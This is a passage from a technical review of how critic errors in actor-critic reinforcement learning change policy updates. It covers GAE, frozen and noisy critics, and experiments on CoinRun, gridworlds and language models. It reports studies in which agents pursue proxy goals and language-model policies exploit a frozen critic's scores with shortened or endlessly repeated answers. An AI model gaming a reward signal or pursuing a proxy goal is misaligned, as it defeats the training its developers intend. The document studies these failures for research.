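With a correct critic, the gap is 1 everywhere. The wrong critic reverses the update once λ^k falls below one half, which first happens at k = 7 for λ = 0.9, k = 14 for λ = 0.95 and k = 69 for λ = 0.99. More data wouldn't prevent the reversal, because these are expected values. Retraining the critic would, since the returns on each branch contradict its estimates. If the critic is frozen, the error stays for the whole run.

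Even where the sign is right, the update can point in a different direction from the one a correct critic gives. Suppose an agent faces two such choices equally often, with a separate weight for each, and the reward comes after 1 step in one and after 10 in the other. With a correct critic, both weights grow at the same rate. With the wrong critic at λ = 0.95, the gaps are 0.90 and 0.20, so the update turns by about 33 degrees toward the choice with the earlier reward.

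### Which errors matter

An error in V affects the direction of the average update only if the agent's actions change how much of that error lies ahead. A critic that gives 0.7 to every state on both branches leaves a gap of λ^k between their targets, which is small for distant rewards but never negative. Replacing the critic with a constant can still change the agent's preferences between rewards at different distances. With a critic of zero and λ = 0.95, a reward of 1 after 40 steps adds 0.13 to the target, while a reward of 0.5 after 5 steps adds 0.39, so the agent learns to take the smaller, earlier reward even though γ = 1.

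Cheng and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to an existing critic is harmless when episodes never end. In episodes that do end, the program normally sets the value after the last step to zero, and the constant isn't added there. With γ = 1, adding c to every other value changes the advantage of an action by −cλ^(n−1), where n is the number of steps left, counting the present one. This is just another baseline if every episode has the same length and the time step can be determined from the critic's input, but not if the agent can decide when to stop. With c = 1 and λ = 0.95, the advantage of an action that ends the episode falls by 1, while that of an action with 49 more steps after it falls by only 0.08. A critic that is uniformly too high therefore encourages long episodes and one that is uniformly too low encourages short ones, and explained variance doesn't detect either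 error.

Because the GAE formula is linear in V, mean-zero noise in the critic averages out of the update even at λ < 1, provided it is drawn afresh each time and independently of the actions and rewards. If the experimenter instead draws the noise once per state and keeps it, it acts as a fixed error and can change the average update when λ < 1.

Changing the direction of the average update can also improve learning. *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that bias in the update can speed up or slow down learning, depending on whether it points with or against the true gradient. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Cheng and colleagues used a fixed h fitted to logged returns and got their best results with λ at about 0.95. Raising λ above 0.98 lowered performance, even though it brought the new problem closer to the real one.

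### A wrong critic in a language model

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on mathematics problems that need long reasoning, with λ = 0.95 and a critic that started as a copy of a reward model. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and the scores fell. The answer checker was unlikely to favor short responses, so the team looked at the advantages and found them too high for early tokens. The reward model from which the critic was copied had learned to score only finished responses, and it tended to give unfinished ones low scores.

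They conclude that the model shortened its responses because it favoured early tokens. The formula above suggests a more exact explanation. An estimate of V(s_t) that is too low raises the advantage of every possible next token equally, so this effect cancels on average. But the states shortly after s_t are also undervalued, and at λ = 0.95 their estimated values make up most of the target. Continuing to write then looks worse than finishing, as it does when a critic's estimates are too low and the agent can end the episode.

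Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on responses from a fixed policy, and used separate values of λ for the two networks, 1 for the critic's regression targets and 0.95 for the actor's advantages. Together, these changes raised the score on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 5.6 with ordinary PPO to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025), a later method for long reasoning, also uses separate values. With separate values, the actor's λ determines how much the critic's errors affect the policy, while the critic's λ affects only the size of those errors.

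The paper justifies the separate settings by arguing, incorrectly for λ < 1, that plugging in an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. The derivation correctly drops −V(s_t), but V remains in the multi-step returns that make up the rest of the target. In the two-branch example, an arbitrary value function turns a gap of 1 into −0.85 at 50 steps. Swapping the critic could therefore reverse the update direction, which an experimenter who relied on the paper's claim would not expect.

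### Critics that score actions

A critic that estimates Q(s,a) can replace the return altogether. In the policy gradient of Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, the policy has its own function approximator, separate from the value function. With a learned critic Q̂ in place of the true Q, the expected update in a state is

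Σ_a ∇_θ π_θ(a|s) · Q̂(s,a)

An error in Q̂ that is the same for every action in a state cancels out of the average update, by the same proof as before. Any other error can change the update's direction, and the formula contains no observed return to counteract it. If Q̂ is 0.4 for L and 0.6 for R, the update favours R, regardless of the rewards each branch actually gives.

In one case, replacing the true Q with an approximation Q̂ leaves the average update exactly unchanged. This happens when Q̂ is a weighted sum of the components of ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s), with weights fitted to the true Q by least squares on the policy's own states and actions. The fitting error is then uncorrelated with those components, and the average update depends on Q only through its correlation with them. Such a critic is called compatible. *All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* notes that the condition is hard to satisfy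 beyond linear critics, so this exception is of little help with neural networks.

In DDPG and TD3, as in soft actor-critic, the actor climbs Q directly, but it outputs a single action μ_θ(s) per state. As *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) describes, the update chains two gradients together:

∇_θ μ_θ(s) · ∇_a Q̂(s,a), evaluated at a = μ_θ(s)

Here the actor's update depends only on the slope of Q̂ with respect to the action, but the critic is trained to fit values. Suppose the true Q is −(a − 0.5)² and the actor currently outputs 0, where the slope is 1 and moves the actor toward the best action, 0.5. Adding −0.01 sin(1000a) to the critic changes its values by at most 0.01, but the slope at 0 becomes −9, so the actor moves away from 0.5. *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2024) warns that the update may not even be an ascent direction.

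Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, trained a DDPG critic on a problem with one state and actions from −1 to 1, where only actions in a narrow interval around 0.5 earned a reward. The learned critic varied irregularly across the actions, and its slopes were noisy. A perfect critic wouldn't have helped the actor either, because the true Q has zero slope on both sides of the interval. An actor that starts outside the interval can learn only from how the network smooths the jump in Q at the interval's edges, and two critics with nearly equal errors could send it in opposite directions.

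Zero-mean errors in a Q critic don't reliably average out. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) explains why for algorithms that pick the action with the highest estimate. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 at random, the higher estimate averages +0.5. Training then passes this excess on to the values of earlier states. The paper proves a similar result for deterministic actors under some basic assumptions.

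### What to expect from each estimator

The table applies when the policy and critic are separate networks, updates are not clipped, and the critic has not been fitted to the current batch before advantages are computed. "None" means that changing the critic does not change the average update direction. "Some" means that observed rewards still counteract the critic's errors but may not outweigh them. "Full" means that the critic supplies the whole signal except for the immediate reward, if the estimator uses it. If an agent trained with a "none" estimator learns a different policy, the experimenter should look for the cause in the update variance or in a failure of one of the conditions above.

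| Estimator and change to the critic | Possible effect on direction | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| GAE at λ = 1, any change to V | None | Noisier or steadier updates with the same average |
| GAE at λ < 1, fresh zero-mean noise on V | None | Noisier updates with the same average |
| GAE at λ < 1, the same constant added to V | None in endless or fixed-length episodes, otherwise some | Longer episodes if V is too high, shorter if too low |
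| GAE at λ < 1, a constant in place of V | Some | Less weight on distant rewards |
| GAE at λ < 1, a V whose errors differ between branches | Some | Larger effects for lower λ and later rewards, up to a reversal |
| GAE at λ = 0, a V whose errors differ between branches | Full | Only the immediate reward opposes the critic |
| Q as the weight on each action's gradient | Full | Only errors shared by all actions in a state are sure to cancel |
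| Q that the actor climbs directly | Full | The slope in the action decides, even if the values are accurate |

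## Stating the claim and choosing what to measure in the policy

Saying that the critic matters can mean that the critic changes how fast the agent learns, how well the agent scores at the end, or what the agent ends up pursuing. An experimenter should decide which claim to test before training any agents, because each needs a different measure.

A learning curve, which plots average return against environment steps, shows how fast an agent learns. One measure of speed is the number of steps the agent needs to reach a return chosen in advance. The final score is the average return on new levels of the same kind as the training levels, measured after the curve has flattened. If training stops earlier, slow learning looks like a worse policy. For example, an agent with a frozen critic might need 150 million steps to reach the score that an intact agent reaches in 50 million. An experimenter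 who stopped at 100 million steps would wrongly conclude that freezing the critic caused a lasting loss.

### Why the score can miss the goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains when agents with the same score can still pursue different goals. It compares the true goal, which the reward encodes, with a proxy goal that usually calls for the same behaviour. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing otherwise.

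Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels, so its average training return is at most α below the best possible. At α = 0.01 the gap is at most 0.01, which variation between seeds could easily hide. In the standard CoinRun training levels α is zero, so the training score contains no information about whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the wall.

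Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained PPO agents to control a mouse searching a maze for cheese. In most training levels the cheese was in the top left corner. With ordinary random sampling of levels, the agents went to the corner and ignored the cheese until about 10% of training levels had cheese elsewhere. In a second environment, where the cheese was usually on a dish, about 1% was enough. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when 2% of levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

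Any effect of the critic on the agent's goal is probably easiest to detect near these thresholds. Whatever their critics, all agents may head for the corner well below a threshold and for the cheese well above it.

Training time can also affect the goal. In the dish environment, much longer training made the agents slightly more likely to pursue the cheese. An experimenter should compare goals both after equal numbers of steps and between saved policies with equal training returns. The comparison at equal steps includes any effect of slower learning on the goal. Matching on return removes much of this effect, but the comparison is no longer randomized, because the critic also affects when an agent reaches a given return.

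### Test levels that separate the candidate goals

The remedy is to test the finished policies on levels where the candidate goals would produce different behaviour. In CoinRun, an agent could have at least three goals, which are to reach the coin, to reach the end wall, or to move right. The table shows the behaviour each would produce.

| Test level | Pursues the coin | Pursues the end wall | Moves right |
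|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end wall | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Coin on a ledge off the main route, solid wall | Goes to the ledge | Stops at the wall | Stops at the wall |
| Coin on a ledge off the main route, permeable wall | Goes to the ledge | Stops at the wall | Passes through the wall |

A damaged critic may also make the agent less competent, which can look like a change of goal. Suppose that in the second kind of level an intact agent gets the coin 57% of the time, misses it and reaches the wall 38% of the time, and dies or gets stuck 5% of the time. With a frozen critic, the figures are 42%, 28% and 30%. The agent with the frozen critic ends up at the wall less often, but in the levels they finish, both agents get the coin 60% of the time. In this invented example, freezing the critic made the agent less competent but probably didn't change its goal.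 We can't be sure because the levels they finish are a selected group, and the deadliest levels might also have the most awkward coins. It is safest to report all three shares.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues separate the two failures by scoring each policy on both goals. On distinguishing levels, their agents scored low for reaching the cheese but high for visiting the corner, so they were still competent. An agent that had lost its competence would score low on both. For more detail, they also moved the cheese to 122 different positions in one maze and mapped where the agent still found it.

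Langosco and colleagues have a more formal test, which compares how probable an agent's path is under noisy pursuit of some goal and under a fixed rule that reacts only to what lies directly ahead. In a small gridworld, the test classified paths to the goal's old position as goal-directed, and paths that wandered at random after the starting point changed as not goal-directed. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the three shares are more practical for CoinRun.

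A success rate also needs a baseline, because the agent sometimes bumps into the coin by accident. The agent in *CoinRun* beat its baseline by less than four percentage points, only 8% of the difference between the baseline and a perfect score. A perfect score may be impossible. Some of the test mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated have no solution, so they used agents whose training levels were all distinguishing levels as the upper reference.

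### Comparing action probabilities

Test levels reveal only the differences that someone thought to test for. A broader measure compares the action probabilities of two policies on a fixed set of states, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(π₁ ‖ π₂) = Σ_a π₁(a|s) · log[ π₁(a|s) / π₂(a|s) ]

The KL divergence between two policies is zero if they agree exactly. If one policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and the other with 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.37 in one direction and 0.51 in the other, so the experimenter has to choose one direction or average the two. Every comparison should use the same set of states, drawn in equal numbers from all arms, because an intact agent may rarely visit the states that an altered agent reaches.

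Two runs with intact critics but different seeds will also diverge, so only divergence beyond that amount is evidence that the critic had an effect. Even then, the size of the divergence doesn't show what changed. Two policies can differ greatly in states where the choice of action doesn't matter, while a small shift at one fork in the level can send the agent somewhere else.

A variant that is more informative about goals measures the divergence between a single policy's outputs in two states that differ in one feature. A value near zero means that the feature has little or no effect on the policy's output. Suau (2025) used this measure in *Breaking Habits*, in an experiment that comes close to removing the critic.

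### Training with and without the baseline

Suau's main example is a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent observes its position and whether it has the key, and it earns a reward for reaching the door with the key. In training it always starts near the key and picks it up first. It almost always has the key when it approaches the door, so a policy based only on position does well. In the test the agent starts next to the door without the key. Under that policy, it goes to the door and earns nothing.

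Suau trained some agents on advantages and others on raw Q-values, without subtracting V(s). He used three gridworlds and ten seeds, with both PPO and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method without clipping. The agents trained on advantages did well in the training and test versions of all three gridworlds. Those trained on Q-values did poorly in the test versions because, as the divergence measure showed, their action probabilities could become almost independent of the key, while the agents trained on advantages continued to use it.

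Suau's numbers for the square next to the door show how a baseline could do this. The critic receives only the agent's position. When the policy picks the best action half the time, the agent has the key on 83% of its visits to this square. Moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, so training on Q-values reinforces the move when the agent has the key and does nothing when it doesn't. The corresponding advantages are 0.305 and −0.695, and they become 0.006 and −0.994 once the policy picks the best action 90% of the time. Moving right with the key then has almost no effect on the policy, but the rare attempt without it still produces a strong correction.

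By the baseline proof, the average update is the same in both cases, and Suau accepts that the difference would disappear with exact gradients. He attributes the effect to small batches, which may contain no example of the rare state. Larger batches helped the agents trained on Q-values in two of the gridworlds, which supports his explanation, but had little effect in the third. Clipping is an unlikely cause, because REINFORCE, which doesn't use it, gave similar results.

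Normalizing the advantages removed the benefit in the corridor, probably because it scales tiny advantages up to normal size in batches that contain only routine successes. An experimenter who swaps critics with normalization on could miss an effect that would appear without it.

The experiment supports the claim that a baseline can affect which features a policy relies on, at least in tiny environments designed to expose this problem. Suau draws no conclusion about more complex environments. The experiment also does not establish the mechanism. In one gridworld, agents trained on Q-values settled on a single path for each signal, while agents trained on advantages kept using several. The advantage-trained agents therefore trained on more varied data, which might itself explain their better test results.

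### The CoinRun critic

Suau changed the training and examined the policy, whereas Langosco and colleagues compared the finished critic with the finished actor without changing the training. Their actor and critic shared a large convolutional part and had separate outputs. Using 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, they found that a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's output.

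They also computed how strongly each pixel influenced the critic's output. These maps were less clear. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the team says the coin might still have had some influence.

Their other test was the permeable end wall. The agent ran through it all 114 times, although the critic's output peaked just before the wall (around step 35 in the episode they illustrate). If the agent had stopped even 3% of the time, 114 passes in a row would have been unlikely. These are 114 encounters rather than 114 trained agents, however, so they provide little evidence about how an agent trained from another seed would behave.

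The result shows that an actor and its critic can disagree, since the actor does not stay in the state with the highest critic value. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two have different inductive biases, meaning they generalize differently from the same experience. That is plausible, but the critic also learned to predict returns while the actor learned from advantages, and this difference in training targets could produce the disagreement without any difference in bias.

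Without retraining, these tests can't settle whether the critic caused the actor's habit of running right, and the disagreement at the wall doesn't rule it out. A critic whose values rise towards the wall gives higher advantages to steps that bring the agent closer, and an actor could learn from this to move right everywhere. The settings left plenty of room for such an influence. At their λ of 0.95, a coin 35 steps away enters the advantage of the first action at only 17% of its proper weight, and the critic's values have to make up the rest. But the coin's own reward also reinforces moving right, so the same habit could have arisen with a critic that output a constant. (A later section sets out a retraining design for CoinRun that could decide this.)

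### Are the critic's values the agent's values?

Langosco and colleagues describe the critic as having its own proxy objective, which raises the question of whether we can read an agent's values from its critic. Herd (2023), in *Human preferences as RL critic values*, argues that for people, we largely could. He thinks the brain's dopamine system works much like a critic, and that what we call our values are its estimates of future reward. He hopes advanced AI systems will have a similar part, because developers could then adjust a system's goals directly. For example, they could prompt the system to think about human flourishing and increase the value the critic assigns to whatever is active in the network at that moment.

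Herd acknowledges how far this goes beyond the evidence. Most of the good data come from animals making short, simple predictions, such as that food will arrive three seconds after a light. His account also requires a system that explicitly represents its current goals, which he says today's systems don't do.

A commenter beneath the post objects that heroin would excite the reward system of almost anyone who took it, yet most people don't want it. The commenter argues that the critic governs how the actor learns, but the resulting preferences are in the actor and depend on the person's history, so examining the critic alone isn't enough to learn what the person values. Herd replies that the actor behaves as the critic trained it to, so the critic is still in charge, "minus generalization errors". He adds that the critic is directly in charge when a person imagines an outcome and judges how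 good it would be.

In a related essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that in methods such as PPO, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, so an agent rewarded for putting away trash may come to pursue tidy rooms rather than reward. The essay reports no experiments and isn't about critics, but its reasoning also applies to them, because a critic's output, like reward, reaches a PPO actor only as part of a weight on its updates.

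Much of the disagreement depends on whether the trained system uses its critic to choose actions. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by searching ahead, scores future positions with its value network, so replacing this critic would change its moves without retraining. Herd has a strong case for such systems. A PPO agent chooses its actions without the critic, so only his other claim could be true of it, that training transfers the critic's values to the actor.

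### Predictions that retraining could refute

If that claim is right, agents that receive the same rewards but train with different critics should end up pursuing what their own critics rate highly. One could test this by training one group with a fixed critic that gives high values near the coin and another with a fixed critic that gives high values near the wall. The training set must include some levels where the coin and the wall are apart. In the standard CoinRun levels the coin is always at the wall, so both critics could give the same output for every state the agent visits. If the policy and critic are separate networks, the two groups would then receive identical updates, even if their critics differ on other states. If both groups headed for the same place in the test levels despite large differences between their critics, that would be strong evidence against Herd's view.

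In the commenter's view, an agent's behaviour depends on its earlier critics as well as its last one. To test this, an experimenter could train some agents with the wall critic and others with the coin critic, then give all of them the coin critic for the rest of training. It would count against the commenter if the early critic had no effect on behaviour in the test levels. Herd expects the critic to train new habits over time, so he could accept a difference that fades. To prevent his view from being compatible with any result, the experimenter must decide in advance how long the second phase will last and how much mismatch between critic and behaviour can be attributed to generalization error.

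A more sceptical view is that the critic affects only how fast the agent learns, and that the agent's goal comes from the rewards, the levels and the actor's network. If so, agents with equal training returns should behave alike in the test levels, apart from the usual variation between seeds. Suau's results already count against this view in small gridworlds.

Repeating the comparisons at λ = 1, with separate networks and no clipping or normalization, would help identify the mechanism, because the critic can't change the average update in that setup. If the two groups still ended up with different goals, the likely cause would be an effect of sampling noise like the one Suau proposes.

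## Freezing the critic

Stopping the critic's updates is easy, but what the run tests depends on which critic the experimenter freezes and where the actor starts.

### Setting up the frozen arm

An untrained critic contains no information about the reward, so freezing it tests whether the actor needs that information from the critic. However, random values can be much worse than none. When Li and colleagues began training a critic for a language model, its average prediction was about −5.5, although every return was 0 or 1, and its explained variance was −32. An actor trained with such a critic may fail because of the noise, so the experiment also needs an arm that replaces the critic with a constant.

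A critic from early in training has learned something about the reward, but it estimates the returns of a weak policy. Freezing it tests whether later updates to the critic matter. Freezing the final critic tests whether an actor can learn from the values of a fully trained critic. The final critic has learned from data that a restarted actor hasn't collected yet, so fast learning at the start isn't evidence that updating the critic is unnecessary.

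The actor can restart from its initial weights or continue from the checkpoint where the critic was frozen. If it restarts, it trains with the frozen critic throughout. But if that critic comes from the end of the original run, the mismatch is probably greatest at the start, when an untrained actor learns from value estimates for a competent policy. If the actor continues, it matches the critic at first and then drifts away from it, but it keeps what it learned from earlier versions of the critic. In both cases, the control run should start from the same actor, critic and seed, and keep updating the critic.

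If the actor and critic share layers, the actor's updates will change the critic's output even when the critic's own weights stay fixed, so the experimenter has to freeze a separate copy of the critic. The experimenter can catch this mistake by saving a few hundred states at the start and checking at the end that the critic's outputs on them are identical.

During the run, the experimenter should log explained variance on fresh data from the current policy, to measure how well the critic predicts returns as the policy leaves the states the critic learned from. These returns must come from the real reward. Li and colleagues scored their frozen critic against a reward that the critic itself had produced, and they note that the resulting score isn't comparable with a trained critic's. Explained variance ignores constant shifts, so the log should also include the average error.

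### How a stale critic differs from a missing one

A stale critic gives the values of an earlier policy, which may still be useful. Suppose an agent, with no discounting, can take a reward of 0.6 immediately or walk k steps to a fork, where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The original policy chooses at random at the fork, so the critic correctly values every state on the walk at 0.5. The experimenter then freezes the critic, and the actor learns always to choose the action that gives 1.

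The walk is now worth 1, but the GAE target for setting out on it is

0.5(1 − λ^k) + λ^k = 0.5 + 0.5λ^k

At λ = 0.95 this target falls below 0.6 once the walk is 32 steps or longer, so the agent learns to take the smaller reward. If the critic kept learning, its estimates along the walk would rise towards 1 and the agent would switch to the larger reward, provided it still tried the walk sometimes. With a constant critic of zero, the target is λ^k, which falls below 0.6 at 10 steps. On a 20-step walk, the agent therefore learns to take the larger reward with the stale critic but the smaller one with the zero critic. At λ = 1 both critics lead to the right choice on average.

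A stale critic has the greatest effect when it supplies the whole learning signal. *Reinforcement Learning by Value Gradients* (2008) points out that training an ideal actor to convergence on a fixed critic is equivalent to having no actor and always taking the action the critic rates highest. Ordinary training alternates between estimating a policy's values and improving the policy, and freezing the critic in this setting ends the alternation after one round.

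Pan and colleagues replaced the critic's values with the batch average for the first 50 training steps on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and the first 25 on FrozenLake, a small gridworld. The critic kept learning during these steps, so it was up to date when they started using it again. Both runs did better than ordinary PPO, which is evidence that a bad critic can be worse than none, but the experiment didn't test the effect of using outdated values.

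### A frozen critic that also supplies the reward

Li and colleagues ran the most detailed frozen-critic experiment, in *Unlocking the Critic*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on worked solutions, then trained it with PPO on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They took the policy from step 700 and the critic from step 800, when the critic had learned from 563,200 checked responses. They froze the critic and continued training the policy, using the critic's output as both the reward and the baseline.

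To see whether the critic was good enough, they measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct response above a random incorrect one. This was 0.96 on responses from policies near step 800 and 0.94 on responses from much earlier ones. When comparing attempts at the same problem, the AUC averaged 0.84, compared with 0.58 for always preferring the shorter response. It was 0.75 when they excluded responses that hadn't finished within the length limit, which are rarely correct and so make the ranking easier.

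The critic also tended to score longer responses lower, with a correlation of −0.43 between length and score among responses to the same problem with the same outcome. Li and colleagues estimated this trend separately for correct and incorrect responses, subtracted it from the score, and gave a reward of 1 if the result exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. This reward matched the answer checker on 93.4% of the 512 responses they used to set the threshold.

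Three runs trained with this reward and no labels did about as well as PPO with the checker. Over the last ten evaluations, they averaged 22.1% on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), compared with 22.5% for PPO. On AMC 2023, an easier competition, they averaged 72.3%, compared with 74.7% for PPO.

PPO's gain was small, however. Averaged over four tests, PPO scored 41.8% at step 300 and the one label-free run tested scored 41.1%, compared with 40.0% for the policy they started from. On the training problems, PPO raised the success rate from 52.2% to 55.8%, and the label-free runs raised it from about 52% to between 53% and 54%. PPO ran only once, and the label-free runs shared their recorded seed settings, so the spread between seeds is unknown.

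In an earlier run without the threshold, which used the critic's raw value as the reward, the policy stopped reasoning. Within 100 steps, its responses became 73% shorter and its accuracy fell by 17 points. By step 230, accuracy had fallen by 32 points. Meanwhile, the critic's average score rose from 0.19 above the true success rate to 0.70 above it.

Li and colleagues then used the score itself as the reward and varied how strongly they corrected it for length. They measured the strength of the correction by how much it varied among responses to the same problem, as a percentage of the score gap between correct and incorrect responses. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2026, where the starting policy had an accuracy of 21.2%.

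| Reward | Peak | End | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker (PPO) | 25.0 | 21.7 | About the same |
| Thresholded score, mean of three runs | 25.7 | 21.2 | 2–7% shorter |
| Score, no correction | 23.8 | 17.1 | 35% shorter |
| Score, 16% correction | 24.2 | 22.1 | 4% shorter |
| Score, 34% correction | 25.4 | 19.6 | 13% longer |
| Score, 56% correction | 29.2 | 16.2 | 34% longer |
| Score, 56% correction, no critic baseline | 28.3 | 15.8 | 33% longer |

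The score of the run with the strongest correction rose well above PPO's and then fell below where it started. By step 250, its responses stated an answer 68 times on average, up from 1.8 at the start, and most never finished. The peak score is the best of many noisy evaluations on 30 problems. Li and colleagues adjust for this, which lowers the peak from 29.2 to 25.7, still above the thresholded runs' adjusted 21.4 to 22.7.

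The run in the last row of the table used GRPO's group average as its baseline, and the critic supplied only the reward. Accuracy rose and fell in much the same way, so the frozen baseline isn't necessary for this failure.

### Why the two roles differ

With γ = λ = 1, each token's advantage in the label-free runs, before normalization, is r̂ − V(s_t), where r̂ is the reward computed from the critic's score for the whole response. Both terms come from the same frozen network, but V(s_t) is a baseline that doesn't depend on what the policy writes next, so it cancels from the average update and leaves only r̂. On average, the policy therefore learns to write responses that the critic scores highly, whether or not they are correct.

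Because of its length bias, the critic scored short correct responses 0.92 on average and long ones 0.61. This error makes the updates noisier when the scores serve as a baseline, but it favours neither length on average. If the scores are the reward instead, short correct responses receive 0.31 more on average than long ones, and no observed outcome corrects the error.

A critic that serves only as a baseline is a mediator between the checker's verdicts and the policy, but one that supplies the reward replaces the verdicts as the cause. The verdicts can then influence further training only through what the starting policy and the critic learned from them earlier.

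### The arm that nobody ran

Supervised PPO and the label-free runs differ both in where the reward comes from and in whether the critic keeps learning, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. Li and colleagues also trained a run in which a random half of the responses got the checker's reward. Its critic was frozen, as in all of these runs except supervised PPO, so it also differs from supervised PPO in both respects.

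| Reward | Critic keeps learning | Critic frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Supervised PPO | Missing |
| Checker for half the responses | Missing | 50%-label run |
| Critic's thresholded score | Missing | Three label-free runs |

In the right-hand column, only the reward changes. The 50%-label run averaged 41.3% on the four tests and the label-free run averaged 41.1%, so changing half the rewards made little difference. To isolate the effect of freezing, an experimenter would need to fill the top right cell by training with the checker's reward and using the frozen step-800 critic only as a baseline.

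In this setup, freezing the baseline could do little except add noise, because the actor and critic were separate networks and each batch produced a single update, so PPO's clipping never took effect. The amount of noise depends on how far the policy moves after the freeze. If its success rate on a problem rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the average squared advantage at the start of a response is 0.16 with an up-to-date baseline, 0.52 with the frozen one and 0.80 with no baseline.

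The success rate changed much less than that after step 700. Li and colleagues also used the frozen critic to rescore the responses from supervised PPO and found no significant trend in AUC over 310 steps. AUC measures only ranking, and a baseline can rank responses well while its values are too low. Even so, the missing arm would probably have ended close to PPO. Freezing the critic near the start of the original 800 steps would be a more demanding test, because the policy changed far more there. The policy's average response on the test problems shrank from 8,719 tokens before PPO to 3,793 at step 700.

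Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) leave the same gap in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*. They trained a value model on scored responses, froze it, and used its estimate of Q as the advantage. Their policies matched or beat existing methods on chat benchmarks with 30–40% less GPU memory, but the frozen model replaced the reward model as well as the critic.

One argument against training a critic online is that it is redundant, because a fixed reward model provides no new information. The proof assumes that the frozen critic's estimates stay close to the true values for the current policy, but they may become inaccurate as the policy changes. The critic does receive sample responses from the policy as an extra input, which could let it adjust. A reward model can also score responses that neither it nor the critic has seen before, so refitting the critic to those scores can still correct its errors.

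### Frozen critics that the actor climbs

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison for critics whose estimates the actor is trained directly to raise. The actor is a 105-million-parameter model that turns random noise into text over many small steps, and the critic estimates from the unfinished text whether the answer will be right. In one arm the critic's output layers kept learning from the actor's newest checked answers, while in the other the critic stayed fixed. Both arms started with the same pretrained critic and otherwise used the same recipe.

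The task was Game24, in which the model must make 24 from four given numbers. The model solved 44.0% of the problems before this training. With refitting, it peaked at 58.2% and ended at 57.5%. With the frozen critic, it peaked at 49.3% and ended at 0.5%. The frozen critic came to rate the actor's answers as almost certainly right, while their true success rate in training fell from 78% to zero. Han and colleagues report that better pretraining of the frozen critic didn't prevent the collapse.

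This is good evidence that freezing caused the collapse, though on only one task. It doesn't show that more refitting is always better. When Han and colleagues trained the whole critic instead of only its output layers, accuracy peaked at 49.7% and ended at 49.3%.

They also measured how far an actor can follow a fixed critic. They moved the untrained actor's weights once, in the direction given by the pretrained critic. Moving them a quarter of the distance a full training run covers raised accuracy on Game24 by 4.2 points. Moving them the full distance lowered it by 1.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. On Countdown, a similar arithmetic task, even the full move raised accuracy by 3.9 points, so how far the actor can usefully move varies by task.

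*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) describes a similar pattern with a critic that writes comments on an agent's attempts instead of estimating values. Freezing this critic lowered the agent's final performance in every environment. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent with the frozen critic did well early but fell behind later.

Results from robot control partly point the other way. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, trained actors on recorded data, without any new interaction. Their one-step method estimates Q for the policy that collected the data and keeps this critic fixed while the actor improves. The multi-step and iterative methods re-estimate Q as the actor changes, using the same data. All three penalize the actor for straying from the recorded behaviour. These are average scores over ten seeds:

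| Source of data and robot | Fixed critic | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy, HalfCheetah | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Partly trained policy, Walker2d | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Partly trained policy, Hopper | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Random policy, HalfCheetah | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Random policy, Walker2d | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Random policy, Hopper | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

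The fixed critic won on all three robots when the data came from a partly trained policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain that re-estimating Q for a changed actor relies on the few recorded actions that resemble the actor's own. They add that each round of improvement exploits the errors in the last estimate and passes them on. With data from a random policy, which cover more actions, re-estimation won clearly on HalfCheetah and Hopper. A random policy improved only once also still has much to gain, as in the example of the walk.

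The difference from Game24 probably comes from the data. Han and colleagues refitted their critic to the actor's newest answers, which could correct the critic's errors, whereas re-estimating a critic from a fixed dataset adds no new outcomes. The penalty also matters, because Han and colleagues' actor had nothing keeping it near the region where the critic was accurate. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) shows in a theoretical example that an actor can use an ideal fixed critic to improve in two stages, with the second kept close to the result of the first, and reach a policy that no single penalized step can. Experiments that freeze such a critic should therefore use the same penalty in every arm.

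## Adding noise to the critic

Adding noise to the critic lets the experimenter choose the size of the added error and raise it in steps, whereas freezing leaves whatever errors the critic already has. Two experiments with equally large noise can still test different things, because the effect also depends on how long each state keeps the same random number before a new one is drawn.

### Fresh noise, fixed noise and offsets

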